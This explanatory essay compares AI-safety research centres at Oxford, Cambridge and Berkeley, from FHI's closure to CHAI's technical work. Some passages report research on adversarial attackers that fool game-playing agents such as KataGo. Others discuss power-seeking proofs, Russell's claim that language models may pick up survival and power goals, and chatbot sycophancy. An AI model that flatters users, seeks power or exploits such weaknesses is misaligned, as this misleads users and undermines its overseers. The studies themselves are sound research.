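After learning that a critic was about to publish an email he had written in 1996, at the age of 23, Bostrom published it himself in January 2023 with an apology. The email contained a racist claim about intelligence and a racial slur. The university suspended him during an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to work.

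Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. FHI closed on 16 April. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

### Had FHI outgrown the faculty?

Ough writes in his magazine article that FHI "had become larger than the body that housed it" and attracted more attention and funding. The claims about size and money can be checked against the University of Oxford's 2021 statement, whose income figures cover the years since the previous assessment, in 2014.

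| Part of the faculty | Staff | Research income | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 34 | £8.2m | £1.3m |
| Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics | 21 | £7.7m | £1.4m |
| Global Priorities Institute | 12 | £2.7m | £1.8m |
| Institute for Ethics in AI (opened September 2020) | 6 | Not given | Not given |
| Rest of the faculty | 55 professors and associate professors, plus other researchers | About £8.4m, by subtraction | Not given |

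The claim about size is wrong on these figures. FHI had 34 staff, and roughly 40 at its peak, which is fewer than the faculty's 55 core professors and far fewer than its total of more than 150 philosophers.

Ough is more accurate about money. The faculty won a little over £27 million in outside research funding, and FHI accounted for about 30% of it. Excluding all the research centres, the faculty won only slightly more than FHI did. But the Uehiro Centre, with 21 staff, brought in nearly as much as FHI, so a large income did not by itself make a centre impossible to accommodate.

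The £8.2 million is less than the 2018 grant alone. The most likely explanation is that the faculty counted grants as FHI spent them, which would fit Sandberg's account of the unspent money.

A better version of Ough's claim is that the centres together had outgrown the faculty's administration. Their 73 staff outnumbered the core professors. The faculty wrote that administrative support was particularly important while it was growing so fast, and that it secured more office space before adding researchers to its centres. In 2019 FHI was fitting in desks wherever it could. According to Bostrom, Oxford said it closed the institute because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage it. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom.

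Limited administrative capacity is a believable reason, but it could explain a freeze in 2020 better than a closure in 2024. By the time of the closure, FHI was much smaller than in 2019, so it would have needed less administration unless each remaining member had become very time-consuming to deal with. FHI also had a large unspent grant and could presumably have paid for more administrators, if the donor agreed and the faculty allowed it to hire them.

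### Was it FHI's own fault?

Several people who worked at FHI think it often was costly to deal with. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its administrator before he went to Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He was there in the early 2010s, so the trouble began well before 2018, when some staff say a new chair made it worse. (The 2021 statement names somebody else, Ursula Coope, as chair of the faculty. It also mentions a chair of the Faculty Board, which may have been Timpson's post.)

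Individual offences were minor. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. Ough heard that FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. But many such incidents together would burden a faculty with few administrators, and make it less inclined to do FHI a favour when FHI needed one.

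Cotton-Barratt made a more serious criticism in his resignation letter. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who did not want to put effort into communicating with staff. He wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that the institute had suffered for it. Cotton-Barratt shared the letter with colleagues and some allies, and it eventually reached the faculty, though not through him. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year". Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, described Bostrom's leadership as autocratic and said that his stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political setting.

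Sandberg, who remained loyal to the institute, concedes much of this. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics", badly misjudged several times how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions are more credible because they go against his own interest. They don't excuse every decision by the faculty, which also had a duty to make the arrangement work and could have explained the freeze to the people it affected.

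### The scandals came late

FHI's reputation suffered twice in its last years. The institute had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In the summer of 2022, some FHI staff travelled to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to fund work like theirs. His business collapsed late that year and turned out to be a fraud. The controversy over Bostrom's email followed within months.

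Neither event can explain a freeze that began in 2020. A commenter in the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday* claimed to have advised on a review of FHI's position at Oxford before Bostrom's controversy, and described relations as "already highly dysfunctional". The scandals may still have affected the final decision. When Bostrom asked, the university told him the email had played no part. But the faculty announced the end of the contracts only months after the investigation, when FHI had few friends in Oxford to argue for it.

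### Two neighbours in the same faculty

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in the philosophy faculty in early 2018. It used philosophy and economics to study how to do the most good with limited resources. GPI also had close ties to effective altruism. It employed one of the movement's founders, William MacAskill, and later had offices alongside FHI in Trajan House. GPI stayed open after FHI closed, so association with the movement was not enough to make the faculty close a centre in 2024.

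Ough calls GPI "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". In its first three years, GPI published 15 papers in what the faculty considered top journals. This supports the idea that FHI suffered because its work did not look like philosophy.

But GPI's leader also differed from FHI's. Hilary Greaves was an associate professor in the faculty, working on the philosophy of physics, before she moved into ethics. A small award from a university fund helped her win a larger one, and the faculty changed her duties so that she could prepare the new institute. She knew the people who would judge it, and they had a stake in her success. GPI was also about a third of FHI's size, so we cannot tell how much its more conventional research helped.

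GPI has also closed since Ough wrote his chapter. It might have run out of money, lost its researchers to other work or lost the faculty's support. Only the last would suggest that the faculty was a difficult home even for centres that did ordinary academic work.

The Institute for Ethics in AI is a more direct test of FHI's complaint about hiring. It opened in September 2020, a few months before FHI's freeze, and by 2021 it had arranged a permanent joint post with Oxford's computer science department. According to the university, the holder, Milo Phillips-Brown, would share responsibility for teaching ethics to future AI researchers. The institute had also appointed a senior computer scientist to lead its technical engagement with AI, and planned joint posts with the university's school of government and its internet institute.

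The faculty could evidently cross disciplinary lines when it wanted to. But Phillips-Brown is a philosopher, so the joint post sent a philosopher to teach computer scientists rather than bring a machine learning researcher into philosophy. The senior computer scientist is the stronger counterexample, although the faculty did not describe the terms of the appointment. The new posts also fitted how the faculty already worked. The permanent ones were associate professorships in philosophy, and the institute planned to teach undergraduates as well as do research. FHI, by contrast, mostly wanted fixed-term researchers who would not teach.

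Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced another centre in the philosophy faculty, the Human-Centered AI Lab. It promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing, with, in Ough's view, far more deference to classical philosophy. The faculty was still willing to house work on the future of AI, but only with an entirely new staff.

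## What did Cambridge's humanities-led centres produce?

At Oxford, Bostrom built an institute around questions that interested him. The founders of CSER, the older of Cambridge's two centres, hoped instead "to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards protecting humanity's long-term future. They needed experts from many fields, some of whom already worked at the university. CSER and the newer centre, CFI, worked mainly on policy, ethics and catastrophic risk, and much less on the mathematics and code that might make AI systems safe.

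### How the centres began

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, had been warning since the start of the century that it was the first in 45 million in which one species holds the planet's future in its hands. AI is only one of the powers this argument covers, so the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also studies biological and environmental dangers and tries to develop methods for judging extreme risks of any kind. Stephen Hawking joined its advisory panel, and the centre grew to fourteen full-time staff.

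The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, invited bids for new centres and chose four, including CFI, according to Trinity College, Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, named Huw Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as the centre's leaders at Cambridge. Each partner university would have a "spoke" led by one of its researchers: Bostrom at Oxford, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan at Imperial, and Russell at Berkeley, which received some of the Leverhulme money.

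Three of these five people did technical research on AI, so CFI was less of a humanities project in its design than its present address in Cambridge suggests. It was also more of a network than a laboratory. Price described its mission as building a new community of researchers with strong links to technologists and the policy world, and it did most of its research through separate projects, ten of them when he wrote.

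The Leverhulme Centre seems to have lost its Oxford spoke, most likely because FHI closed. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) described FHI as a participant and the school as FHI's "parent organisation", although FHI's staff belonged to the philosophy faculty. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* now lists spokes only at Imperial and Berkeley.

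Dorian Peters, a designer and associate director of CFI, showed how a spoke could work. In 2023 she was spending two days a week at Imperial, where she helped engineers put CFI's ideas into their methods. She could do this without persuading Cambridge's humanities school to hire an engineer.

### A department made of research centres

In November 2023 Cambridge brought CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) together in the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute called itself an "umbrella structure" under which the three centres would continue their own work and cooperate when opportunities arose.

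The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, but it also functions as a department. When the University of Cambridge (2026) advertised a research post at CSER, it listed the institute as the department. CSER's closest colleagues belong to two other interdisciplinary centres, which also need to make unusual appointments. FHI, by contrast, was a minority in a faculty of philosophers who had a whole subject to cover and their own idea of good work. Cambridge's school administrators could still be slow or unsympathetic, as Oxford's reportedly were, but no single discipline dominates the department.

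CHIA's staff build AI systems, so the Institute for Technology and Humanity is not purely a humanities body. CHIA's director, Anna Korhonen, is a professor of natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The institute's *Academic staff* lists her chair in the faculty of modern languages and linguistics, which may explain why a technical centre is in an arts school.

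The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* introduced the new institute. In it, Korhonen said CHIA's work spanned machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Aleesha Hamid, a doctoral student at CHIA, was improving "eye typing", which lets people who cannot use their hands write by moving their gaze. Others worked on medical diagnosis, checking the news and AI safety. Korhonen also wanted to extend language technology to at least a thousand more languages, since tools such as ChatGPT mainly served speakers of the largest ones.

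The Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) has kept this practical emphasis. Its *Cambridge’s CHIA and Caltech’s LCSSP strengthen collaboration on AI and society* (2026) describes a three-year agreement with a centre for science, society and policy at the California Institute of Technology, with plans for joint research and student exchanges. CHIA's research themes include health, education, sustainability and "responsible AI". Some of this may overlap with alignment, but CHIA mainly aims to make AI useful to people whom AI developers have neglected.

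The University of Cambridge has also grouped the three centres with Cambridge Digital Humanities, whose staff study topics such as face recognition, automatic writing and digital performance. Its *Humanising Our Digital Futures* describes their common purpose as research on the challenges and opportunities of digital technology for individuals, cultures and the environment. CFI fits that description easily, but CSER fits it less well because its subjects include volcanoes and engineered diseases.

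The leadership in 2026 reflects the mixture. Korhonen and the philosopher Stephen Cave jointly direct the institute. Rachel Adams, CFI's executive director, founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on fair and inclusive uses of AI, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. CSER's present director is a historian, as was its director in 2023, Matthew Connelly, who had come from Columbia University.

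### Advice to governments

Much of CSER's work is bringing specialists together and passing their conclusions to officials. It has held more than thirty workshops, on subjects such as the Biological Weapons Convention and gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. It has also applied horizon scanning to biological engineering. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, about a CSER project of that name, describes horizon scanning as an effort to identify the opportunities and threats that come with technological, regulatory and social change.

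The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) says that governments on three continents, technology companies and the United Nations have sought its expertise. It also says that workshops it helped to organise at the Vatican "fed into" the Pope's encyclical on climate change. That influence is hard to measure, because an encyclical has many sources and CSER has an interest in stressing its own part. The workshops do show that the centre was willing to work far outside computer science.

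In 2026 CSER published a report on the misuse of AI. According to Anadolu Agency's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states*, the report warned that advanced systems could make serious cyberattacks cheaper and let many more people carry them out. The researchers thought cybercrime was perhaps the most immediate danger, since AI can find flaws in software, write malicious code and produce convincing fraudulent emails in many languages. They also worried that AI could be used for disinformation and could help people trying to make biological or chemical weapons.

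The report also covered AI agents, which use software and carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision, so people have fewer chances to step in if one behaves unexpectedly. This concern is close to the alignment problem, but the researchers treated it as a matter for public policy. They recommended stricter testing before release, more openness from developers, and closer cooperation between governments, companies and security experts, and did not call for a halt to AI development.

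These recommendations would surprise few people in AI policy. In the week of Anadolu's story, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI might within months help attackers launch very advanced cyberattacks on governments and businesses. CSER was therefore close to official opinion on this point. That position is reasonable for a centre that wants governments to listen, but it makes the report's effect harder to detect.

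CSER's newest policy project, the Evidence Exchange, is broader still. It aims to improve the use of academic evidence in British policy. The government's research funding body supports it, and the university advertised a research post for it that runs until July 2029. Better use of evidence could help a government prepare for a catastrophe, but it would also help with schools and roads. A funder that cared only about existential risk might think the project a diversion, while the civil servants CSER wants to reach may find it the most useful thing the centre does.

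### Present harms and future machines

People who study the effects of AI often disagree about whether to focus on the harm that existing systems do, such as unfair decisions and invasions of privacy, or on machines that may one day equal or surpass human intelligence. Price and his partners promised from the start that CFI would study AI's opportunities and challenges "both short and long term". Their announcement dwelt on the prospect of superhuman machines, so including the short term was a deliberate choice.

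CFI and CSER also ran a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility. Its former deputy director, Jess Whittlestone, has a doctorate in behavioural science and a master's degree in mathematics and philosophy, an example of the kind of training the Cambridge centres valued. She later became head of AI policy at another organisation, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Dr Jess Whittlestone* records.

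Cave has given a practical reason for studying present and future AI together. Legislators who write rules for AI today need some idea of how the technology will work in five or ten years, or they may regulate something that nobody uses any more. This argument is persuasive for the next decade, but it is less helpful for machines that might arrive in fifty years, because a forecast that far ahead would be too uncertain to guide the wording of a statute.

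Connelly, a historian at CSER, thought that people who make decisions about AI should learn from the early development of nuclear weapons, but governments still keep much of that history secret. He considered using machine learning to search a large collection of declassified documents and test what officials call the mosaic theory, which holds that millions of harmless fragments could together reveal something important. He could thus use AI as a research tool and study its dangers in the same project.

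Peters made a similar comparison with social media, whose designers had often put the market ahead of users' wellbeing. She wanted designers of generative AI to consider wellbeing from the beginning.

These arguments connect the near term and the long term through law, history and design. An alignment researcher would instead want to know whether a method that makes today's chatbots follow instructions will still work on a system much cleverer than the people supervising it. Legal and historical research can show why that question matters and who should be held responsible for a failure, but answering the question requires experiments or proofs.

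### Ethics in design and teaching

CFI's work on ethics covers both abstract questions about minds and practical details such as how an app words a request. Peters's main example concerns autonomy, a person's ability to make their own choices. She argued that an app asking for personal information should give a good reason, so that people can make a real decision and do not feel tricked. She compared this to the pandemic, when some leaders simply issued orders and others appealed to people as members of a supportive community. She preferred the second approach and wanted technology to encourage it.

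This kind of research covers problems that a narrow definition of alignment leaves out. An app that tricks people into giving up their data is aligned with the company's intentions but still wrongs the user. Computer scientists can miss this if they judge success by what the designer intended, which is a good reason to have ethicists in the same centre.

Other CFI researchers work on fairness at a larger scale through Desirable Digitalisation, a programme on social justice and environmental sustainability in AI that Cambridge runs with the University of Bonn. The German foundation Stiftung Mercator funds the programme, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant (Part Time, Fixed Term)*, so CFI has not relied entirely on its Leverhulme grant.

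CFI has clearly succeeded in teaching. The institute's centres launched Britain's first master's degree in the ethics of AI, and by late 2023 CFI's course in AI ethics and society was entering its fourth year. Its students included senior people from most of the large technology companies, as well as lawyers, artists, journalists and National Health Service staff. The course reaches people who already decide how their organisations buy or use AI, but they return to their jobs without becoming researchers, whereas CHAI's doctoral programme produces a few specialists who can spend years on alignment.

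### Where were the machine learning students?

In 2023 CFI still hoped to start a doctoral programme. Several academic posts at CFI and CSER are in fields whose students would not normally build learning systems. Lucius Caviola is an assistant professor in social science at CFI. Charlotte Hammer holds a similar post in global risk at CSER, with a focus on health security, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*. Umang Bhatt, an assistant professor in trustworthy AI, is at CHIA.

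The spring 2024 news from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) gives a similar impression. It listed an article on research into the deep future, a comment on climate rules and an editorial on epidemiology. The only item about AI was a grant from Open Philanthropy to Alexandru Marcoci, under a programme for testing how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. Four items from a single spring are too few to measure a research programme. The grant is some evidence that CSER did technical work on AI, although testing what an agent can do differs from designing one that will do what people intend.

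CHIA is in the same arts and humanities school, yet it offers a doctorate in its own subject, and its staff and students develop algorithms. Such a school can evidently house technical AI research, so the lack of machine learning students can't be blamed on the school alone. However, CHIA was already an established centre when the institute opened, and it may have brought its technical staff and students with it. This is better evidence that a humanities school can keep machine learning researchers than that it can attract them from scratch.

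Cambridge could also be flexible about whom it hired. In advertising for a *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*, the university invited applicants with doctorates in subjects such as law, public policy, economics or machine learning. It would also consider people without a doctorate if they had produced serious research in government policy, industry or a charity. Applicants needed to be able to engage with the technical side of AI. FHI's staff would have welcomed such freedom, though this was a junior post and their worst difficulties were with senior ones.

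CSER and CFI probably produced few algorithms because they never set out to become machine learning groups. CSER's founders aimed to reduce many kinds of risk, and CFI's promised to bring computer scientists together with philosophers and social scientists. They announced these aims before the centres had done much research, so the breadth was not a later excuse for a shortage of algorithms. A Cambridge researcher who wanted to train alignment students could look to the engineering department, where some work of that kind took place.

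The centres' leaders still defend that choice. Cave thinks philosophy can help historians, engineers and social scientists talk to one another, and Korhonen says people trained in the humanities should help shape AI from the inside. Peters called CFI "the most genuinely interdisciplinary place I've ever worked". All three were speaking at the launch of their own institute, so they were unlikely to dwell on its weaknesses. A fair critic could accept all this and still argue that a centre with £10 million and a machine learning researcher among its founding leaders should have trained more people to work on alignment.

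Hiring by other institutions is some evidence that they value what the centres offer. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) reports that former members have won tenure and other posts at universities including Toronto, Glasgow and Oxford. In 2026 Google DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin, an associate director of CFI who had come to Cambridge in 2017. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* lists his subjects as machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. For this job the company wanted a philosopher who had spent years studying what AI systems can do, although it could hire machine learning researchers from many universities.

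## What did Berkeley's computer science centre do differently?

Computer scientists already accepted Stuart Russell as one of them when he founded CHAI. He had chaired Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, and students at more than a thousand universities had learned AI from his textbook. He had first written about one of CHAI's central problems, how a machine can work out what somebody wants, almost twenty years earlier.

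### From textbook author to founder

Russell and Peter Norvig first published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, according to Woodson's (2020) interview with Russell for the Carnegie Council. The last chapter had a short section called "What if we do succeed?", but most of the book taught readers to build machines that pursue whatever objective the designer supplies. When Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, asked Russell in *TI pioneer* whether he regretted not building safety and ethics into the book's foundations by 2010, he moved the date back to 1994.

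In August 2013 Russell put the neglected question to his own profession when he chaired a panel at IJCAI, a leading AI conference. He wrote on his slides that success would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last" (Russell, 2013). In *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, Bryson (2013) lists a developer of Google's driverless car and Anders Sandberg of FHI among the speakers, so the Oxford institute was already involved in the discussion.

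A month later Russell gave the opening keynote at an Oxford conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. FHI was only indirectly involved. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013) named the co-host as the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom also directed. PT-AI's *Programme* (2013) gives the title of Russell's talk as "Rationality and Intelligence", also the title of his 1990s paper on how a machine with limited computing power can act rationally. The keynote is therefore better evidence that he was willing to talk to philosophers than that they had changed his mind.

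Russell was soon writing with people from Oxford, including Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's technical researchers. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gave examples of research that could help people benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls.

In *AI could be a disaster for humanity* (Piper, 2019), Russell explained what was wrong with the approach in his own textbook. He compared it to King Midas, who starved after asking for everything he touched to turn to gold. A powerful machine told to bring carbon dioxide back to its historical level might get rid of the people who produce it. Russell doubted that designers could prevent this by listing exceptions, since legislators have been writing tax law for 6,000 years and people still find loopholes. He wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want and to treat human behaviour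 as evidence of it.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Russell had proposed a way to use that evidence, inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998. He and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a reward function, R, which assigns a number to each situation. The program looks for behaviour that earns the most reward over time, usually counting later rewards for less. It maximises the expected value of

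R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are successive situations and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for R. In the simplest version, the program assumes that the person it observes always acts in the best possible way. It then looks for a reward function under which, in every situation, no other action would have led to a higher expected total.

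Many reward functions pass this test. If R is zero everywhere, for example, any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore favoured reward functions that kept rewards simple and made the observed actions much better than the alternatives. This rule is sensible, but it comes from the programmer rather than the behaviour.

The problem gets worse once the program allows for human error. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be playing badly or losing on purpose. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Sören Mindermann proved that a program cannot separate a person's goals from their skill at pursuing them by behaviour alone, even if it prefers the simplest explanation. It also needs some assumptions about how people think, which gives a centre like CHAI a good reason to include psychologists. The proof is also a case of an Oxford researcher finding a limit to Berkeley's favoured method.

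*New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described a cooperative version that Russell and his colleagues had published that month. In this version, which CHAI later called an assistance game, the person can teach the machine instead of only being watched.

### The launch and the forecast

CHAI opened on 29 August 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. The foundation hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. It also expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps build careers in it. It believed that new academic centres were a very common part of successful attempts to create a field.

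In a statement that Conn quotes, Russell announced "a serious attack" on what Bostrom had called "the essential task of our age". The computer science centre's sense of urgency thus came partly from a philosopher, but Russell went on to discuss finding doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, but Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy thought the competition was too tough to count on that money and did not wait for the result.

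When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would consider CHAI's reputation in the field reasonably good. The foundation does not appear to have published the outcome. It later more than doubled its support, so the part about reputation probably came true.

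The claim about spending is doubtful. Russell's other funding in 2016 came to about $2.1 million, of which $1.5 million was spread over ten years, and most of the total was already committed. CHAI could have reached $2 million a year by August 2018 only if it had spent the main grant early or found more donors.

Open Philanthropy's renewal was worth $11,955,246 over five years, including a later adjustment. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) dates the award to January 2021. By June 2022 CHAI had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. CHAI did not hold its first government-funded workshop until October 2022. Although it was in a computer science department, CHAI still relied on the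 kind of donor that supported FHI, but some of its professors had their own government grants.

### How the department shaped the work

In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, five staff and about 30 other researchers, roughly 25 of them doctoral students. In the 18 months to the end of 2021, CHAI's researchers published 54 papers and six of its students completed doctorates. The number of papers overstates CHAI's contribution a little, because it includes work on robotics and general machine learning by professors who would probably have done it without CHAI.

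The centre sent most of its papers to the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, because its leaders thought that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored" and did not want the subject confined to a small community of safety researchers.

To get a paper into these conferences, a researcher usually has to turn a worry about AI into a model and then prove a theorem or run an experiment. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* did this for part of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Alexander Turner and four co-authors, two of them from CHAI, presented it at NeurIPS in 2021. Suppose that one choice leads to a single outcome and another keeps many outcomes within reach. If we shuffle the rewards among the outcomes in every possible way, the best outcome will usually be one of the many, so for most reward functions the best plan keeps options open. Turner and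 his colleagues proved versions of this for a broad class of models.

Their proof made the thesis more exact, but it did not resolve Garfinkel's objection that engineers do not pick goals at random. The proof covers machines that choose the best possible plan, and it counts reward functions regardless of which ones training is likely to produce. It made the scope of the claim clearer but did not show that the claim is true of real systems.

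Students could take up alignment without leaving their department. Rohin Shah began his doctorate in program synthesis, getting computers to write programs. He joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in his fourth year, after deciding that safe AI was important, and later worked on safety at DeepMind. Other former students listed by CHAI went to OpenAI, to professorships at MIT and Princeton, and to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

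The department worked with philosophers. In 2020, Russell taught a graduate course on making decisions for many people at once with professors of economics and philosophy, and the chair of Berkeley's philosophy department became a CHAI affiliate. Andrew Critch of CHAI and David Krueger wrote a long analysis of how AI could cause human extinction, the kind of work FHI might have published. But affiliates had their main jobs elsewhere, so philosophers could contribute to CHAI without building a career there.

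Some of the practical work took place outside the university. Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the separate organisation that employs Russell's assistant, $705,000 for work with CHAI, partly to pay machine learning researchers whom the Initiative had hired. It gave the Initiative another $1,126,160 to set up a computing cluster for CHAI and hire a part-time administrator. A university may be an awkward place to hire programmers and buy computers, even for a centre in a computer science department, but CHAI got around this by working with the Initiative.

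### Beating machines that play well

CHAI's work on adversarial policies tested whether a program that plays a game very well is also hard to trick. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student, and five colleagues studied simulated robots that other researchers had trained to compete against each other. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and an opponent tries to block it. Gleave's team left the runner unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a new blocker against it, with less than 3% of the training steps the runner had received.

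The new blocker never learned to stand up. It collapsed into a strange position on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal one. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner almost always beat the new blocker, though it did worse against normal ones. The new blocker was therefore winning because of what the runner saw, not through physical skill.

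The runner was not an especially strong player, but the 2023 paper on Go, from a team that included Gleave and Russell, showed that a much stronger program could also be fooled. The researchers trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against a program called KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

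Later work made the result look more serious. In 2024 researchers at FAR.ai, the organisation Gleave had co-founded, and their collaborators tried three defences: training on positions from the known attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different neural network design. Some of these stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick. Language models may not have equally severe weaknesses, but high average performance is poor evidence that a system will withstand somebody trying to make it fail.

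### Cooking with people

In the 2019 paper *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Micah Carroll, Shah and five colleagues studied cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a cramped kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish. Both receive the same reward, so neither gains by getting in the other's way.

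Programs often learn games by playing with copies of themselves. In a competitive game such as chess, a program that prepares for a perfect opponent is unlikely to do worse against a weaker one, but in a cooperative game, a partner's mistakes hurt both players. In a game set in a kitchen, for example, a program that has practised only with its copies might always walk clockwise and bump into a person who goes the other way.

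The researchers recorded people playing a cooking game together and built a simple model that imitated them. They then trained a program to play with this model and compared it, across five kitchen layouts, with programs trained with copies of themselves or with a group of other programs. The programs trained without human data did very well with programs like themselves but significantly worse with the human model. In a study with 60 people recruited online, the programs trained with the human model again tended to do better, but by a smaller margin.

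Researchers at DeepMind later cast doubt on the paper's larger lesson. In 2021 they trained a program without human data, using a varied group of partners that included earlier, less skilful versions of the same programs. It worked better with people than a program trained on a human model. Training a program with copies of itself still looks like a bad way to prepare it for people, but the remedy may be more varied partners, not necessarily a better understanding of humans.

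Carroll, Shah and others also found that average scores can hide failures. They borrowed a method from software engineering and wrote tests for unusual situations, such as a partner who behaves oddly. These tests revealed differences between programs that mostly did not show up in their average scores.

### CHAI in 2025 and 2026

CHAI's recent research covers language models as well as the older question of when a machine should defer to a person. One project CHAI lists, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, studies when a program should act on its own and when it should hand control to an expert. The program has to ask rarely enough to be useful but often enough to avoid doing damage. Khanh Nguyen and three colleagues built a public benchmark for this problem and compared several learning methods on it. In a related paper, the same four researchers found that asking for help generally reduces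 the harm when a program has learned the wrong goal, although their methods still had substantial weaknesses.

Other CHAI researchers have proposed a practical definition of political neutrality for AI and a way to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. For its June workshop, CHAI invited posters on subjects including language model safety, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), ethics and governance.

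Russell has become more prominent in politics. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow development of the most advanced AI. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell compared merely slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted governments to forbid the release of an AI system until its developer had shown it was safe, as they do with aeroplanes and medicines.

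### The argument over language models

CHAI wanted to change the foundations of AI, and by that standard it has had little effect on how companies train language models. Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers. Neither step requires the model to track its uncertainty about what the user wants.

Using ratings resembles CHAI's approach in that a program infers a reward from human choices. But developers then typically train the model to score well on that reward as if it were correct, which is close to the fixed objective Russell warned about. Shah and colleagues contrasted reward learning with assistance games in a 2020 workshop paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. In an assistance game, the program keeps learning what the person wants while it acts. For example, a cooking robot could make the pastry while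 its owner was out and ask about the filling when she came home.

CHAI's 2022 report claims that many problems other safety researchers study can be described as assistance games. That may be true, but those researchers did not necessarily need the theory. CHAI's influence on companies is easier to see in the people it trained. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, was the lead author of *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced a test of general knowledge and reasoning unrelated to assistance games. Developers used the test for years to compare language models.

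Russell replies that the companies chose the wrong foundation. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he called language models "imitation humans". He thinks a system trained to imitate the people who wrote its training text will probably acquire their goals, including staying alive, getting rich and gaining power. He also told ERR that further training teaches chatbots to please their users, even with false answers. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he told the summit that training on vast amounts of text was "intrinsically unsafe" and that no amount of "papering over" would fix it.

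His concern about approval is well founded. If people reward agreeable answers, a model trained on those rewards will tend to give them, and CHAI's work on sycophancy began from this weakness. But that work is also in tension with his position, because a technique that makes existing chatbots less sycophantic patches the method he rejects.

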